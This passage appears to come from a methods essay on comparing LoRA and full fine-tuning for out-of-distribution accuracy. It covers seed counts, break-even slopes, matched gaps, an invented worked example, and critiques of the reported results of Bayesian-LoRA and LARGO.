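Showing that two methods are equivalent within a small margin usually takes more seeds than papers report. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points for each method, and ignore the error from test examples. With three seeds per method, the 90% confidence interval extends just over one point either side of the measured difference, so the experiment could not establish equivalence within one point even if it measured no difference. With ten seeds per method, the interval extends about half a point either side, so the experiment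 could establish equivalence within one point if the measured difference were no more than about half a point.

### When no line fits or the ID ranges do not overlap

If the reference models do not follow a line or a simple curve, the report should leave out ρ and show the scatter plot. The matched gap is still valid because it does not use the baseline.

Computing the matched gap requires two methods whose ID accuracies overlap. If they don't overlap, the easiest fix is to save earlier checkpoints of the more accurate method, since it usually passes through lower accuracies during training. A larger rank, longer training or a better learning rate may also raise the less accurate method's ID accuracy.

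If the ranges still do not overlap, the comparison depends on how steeply the baseline rises. The researcher can then report the break-even slope, which is the difference in OOD accuracy divided by the difference in ID accuracy:

break-even slope = [acc_OOD(f) − acc_OOD(g)] / [acc_ID(f) − acc_ID(g)]

Suppose method f is four points more accurate than g on ID data and one point more accurate on OOD data. The break-even slope is 0.25, so f has the higher ρ only if the baseline gains less than 0.25 points of OOD accuracy per point of ID accuracy over that range. Readers can judge whether such a flat baseline is plausible.

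### A comparison from raw runs to a verdict

In this invented example, a researcher compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on one image-text model, starting from its zero-shot final layer. Each method gets four runs, with checkpoints after one, three and ten epochs. Neither method uses weight interpolation. The two shifts are drawings and video frames. The researcher sets an equivalence margin of one point in advance. Each cell lists accuracy on ID data, drawings and video frames, in that order.

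| Run | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, rate 10⁻⁶ | 77, 64, 68 | 80, 63.5, 69 | 82, 63, 69.3 |
| Full, rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 80.5, 63, 68.8 | 83, 62, 69.4 | 85, 60, 68.8 |
| Full, rate 10⁻⁵ | 82, 61, 68 | 84.5, 59.5, 67.5 | 86, 58, 66 |
| Full, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 81, 56, 64 | 84, 54.5, 63 | 85.5, 53, 62 |
| LoRA, rank 16, rate 10⁻⁴ | 75, 64, 67.5 | 79, 64, 68.7 | 81.5, 63.8, 69 |
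| LoRA, rank 16, rate 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 79, 63.5, 68.5 | 82, 63.5, 69.1 | 83, 63.4, 69.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16, rate 10⁻³ | 78, 61, 66.5 | 81, 60.5, 66.8 | 82.5, 59, 66 |
| LoRA, rank 64, rate 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 80, 63, 68.4 | 82.5, 63.2, 69 | 84, 63, 69 |

Trial runs with higher ranks and longer training did not improve either method's ID accuracy. The models selected on ID data therefore have ID accuracies of 86% for full fine-tuning and 84% for LoRA. LoRA's τ is +5 points on drawings and +3 points on video frames.

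The researcher also fits a baseline to 20 other fully fine-tuned networks. The baseline predicts 57% on drawings at 86% ID accuracy and 55% at 84%, so ρ is +1 for full fine-tuning and +8 for LoRA. On video frames, it predicts 67% and 65%, so ρ is −1 and +4. By this measure, LoRA leads by seven points on drawings and five on video frames.

Comparing LoRA with the frontier gives much smaller differences. At 84% ID accuracy, the frontier lies midway between the second full fine-tuning run's checkpoints at 83% and 85%, so its accuracy is 61% on drawings and 69.1% on video frames. LoRA is two points ahead on drawings and 0.1 points behind on video frames.

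To measure these gaps more reliably, the researcher repeats both runs with ten new seeds, saves a full fine-tuning checkpoint near 84%, and tests on OOD images that were not used to trace the frontier.

| Measure | Drawings | Video frames |
|---|---|---|
| τ of LoRA | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| Difference in ρ, other networks as baseline | +7.0 | +5.0 |
| Gap at 84% ID accuracy, first runs | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Gap at 84% ID accuracy, new seeds | +1.8 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5) | −0.1 (90% interval −0.7 to 0.5) |

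On video frames, the methods are equivalent to within one point, and LoRA's raw advantage came from comparing it with a full fine-tuning run that had gone further. On drawings, LoRA keeps an advantage of 1.8 points. The first runs suggest that this advantage depends on ID accuracy, since the gap between the methods' best results was only 0.4 points at 80% ID accuracy. No LoRA run reached 86%, so a user who needs that much ID accuracy has to use full fine-tuning.

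### Bayesian-LoRA: higher ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy

Two recent papers on LoRA variants show what is missing from current practice. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces LoRA's fixed matrices with probability distributions. At test time, the model draws four versions of its weights and combines their predictions. The main aim is better calibration, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The paper also claims the best OOD accuracy on five of six shifts.

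The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Two of the shifts, ARC-C and ARC-E, are also sets of science questions, and the other four are subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. BLoB is an earlier Bayesian version of LoRA. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

| Test set | LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA | Lead over LoRA | Break-even slope against LoRA |
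|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA (ID) | 77.7 | 81.5 | 81.6 | +3.9 | – |
| ARC-C | 67.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 | +1.6 | 0.41 |
| ARC-E | 77.7 | 76.3 | 78.9 | +1.2 | 0.31 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.3 | +4.3 | 1.10 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 42.3 | 37.5 | −3.7 | −0.95 |
| Law | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.9 | +0.5 | 0.13 |
| Health | 48.3 | 47.3 | 50.6 | +2.3 | 0.59 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the highest ID accuracy of the nine methods in the paper, which may explain some of its OOD lead. It beats LoRA by 3.9 points ID and by an average of 1.0 point on the six shifts, so the break-even slope is 0.26. Slopes were about one for the question-answering shifts that Miller and colleagues studied. If the slope were also one here, the expected OOD gain would be 3.9 points, and Bayesian-LoRA would have a lower ρ than LoRA on every shift except computer science.

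BLoB, however, gains 3.8 points over LoRA on OBQA but only 0.2 points on average over the six shifts. If that is typical of models that do better on OBQA, Bayesian-LoRA's ID gain predicts very little of its OOD lead.

The paper's data aren't enough to tell which is right. Seven of the nine methods have ID accuracies between 77.0% and 78.2%, and the other two are near 81.5%, so any slope would depend almost entirely on those two. Plain LoRA runs that reach 81.6% would help, as would earlier Bayesian-LoRA checkpoints at about 77.7%. The checkpoints might need no new training, because Lin and colleagues evaluated their models every two epochs.

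The comparison with BLoB needs no baseline, since the two methods differ by only 0.1 points in ID accuracy. Bayesian-LoRA leads by 0.9 points on average. It leads by 1.7 to 3.3 points on four shifts and by 0.5 on law, but trails by 4.8 on engineering. On law, the lead is well within BLoB's standard deviation of 1.2 points over three seeds, and a version of LoRA with dropout ties with Bayesian-LoRA for first place. The engineering result probably has a larger sampling error than the health result, because the engineering set covers one subject while the health set combines seven.

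The comparison used the same learning rate and weight decay for all methods. A separate search over these two settings raised Bayesian-LoRA's accuracy on OBQA from 81.6% to 82.8%, but the paper reports no such search for plain LoRA. It is therefore unclear how much of the original 3.9-point in-distribution lead would remain if both methods were well tuned.

### LARGO: a small lead without intervals

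*LARGO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds learned limits to LoRA on how far each layer can move from its pretrained weights, and starts LoRA's matrices from the main components of those weights. The table compares LARGO with full fine-tuning, LoRA and FTP, which trains all the weights but also limits how far they move. For DomainNet, the models were trained on real photographs, and the OOD score is the average over four other styles. For ImageNet, the OOD score is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

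| Method | DomainNet ID | DomainNet OOD | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.68 | 33.37 | 76.47 | 33.70 |
| LoRA | 72.64 | 30.31 | 72.15 | 31.12 |
| FTP | 70.00 | 28.54 | 76.54 | 34.82 |
| LARGO | 72.92 | 34.26 | 76.66 | 34.97 |

On DomainNet, LARGO's OOD accuracy is 0.89 points higher than full fine-tuning's, and its ID accuracy is slightly lower in the paper's table. That favours LARGO, because a baseline that rises with ID accuracy would predict a lower OOD score for it. But the paper's text gives LARGO's ID accuracy as 73.92%, which is a point higher than in the table and above full fine-tuning's. A rough line through the paper's other methods, excluding linear probing, rises about 1.2 points in OOD accuracy per point of ID accuracy. With that slope, LARGO's lead over full fine-tuning in ρ is 1.8 points if the table is right and 0.6 if the text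 is right.

Zhang and colleagues give no intervals for these results, and their other experiments suggest that 0.89 points is a small difference. When they trained on half of the DomainNet data, two versions of LARGO with different settings both reached 72.8% ID accuracy but differed by 1.15 points OOD. They also compare settings partly by their OOD averages, and they say their search was not exhaustive.

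The ImageNet results come closer to a matched comparison, since LARGO leads full fine-tuning by 0.19 points ID and 1.27 points OOD. Its OOD lead comes from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, while full fine-tuning is 1.1 points better on ImageNet-A. FTP trains all the weights and still comes within 0.15 points of LARGO's OOD average, so on this dataset the gain may come from limiting how far the weights move and not from the low rank.

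LARGO's larger lead over plain LoRA on ImageNet is harder to interpret because all methods there used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which may have been too low for LoRA and linear probing. LoRA's ID accuracy was 4.3 points below that of full fine-tuning, and linear probing reached only 23.6%. A proper learning-rate search could therefore change the ranking.

### Do users need ρ at all?

When users choose between finished models, they have good reason to compare accuracy rather than ρ. Someone who has to classify drawings wants the model that gets the most drawings right, even if another model exceeds its predicted OOD accuracy by more. If 30% of a user's data will come from the shifted distribution, the sensible score is 0.7 times the ID accuracy plus 0.3 times the OOD accuracy.

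Even so, a user choosing a method for future projects needs to know why one model did better. In the worked example, only the matched comparison showed that full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate could also have produced the three-point gain on video frames.

Users also seldom know exactly which shift they will face, so a benchmark's OOD accuracy is only a guide to accuracy on their own data. If they have labelled examples from the new distribution, they can reasonably use them to select settings. But they could also train on them, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that collecting a small labelled set would often be the easiest solution.

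The objection is right that reporting only ρ or only matched gaps is risky. A method may be ahead at 75% ID accuracy but have no advantage at 85%, the accuracy of the model every user would choose. The report should therefore give the range of ID accuracies over which a gap holds and indicate whether the models users would select fall within it.
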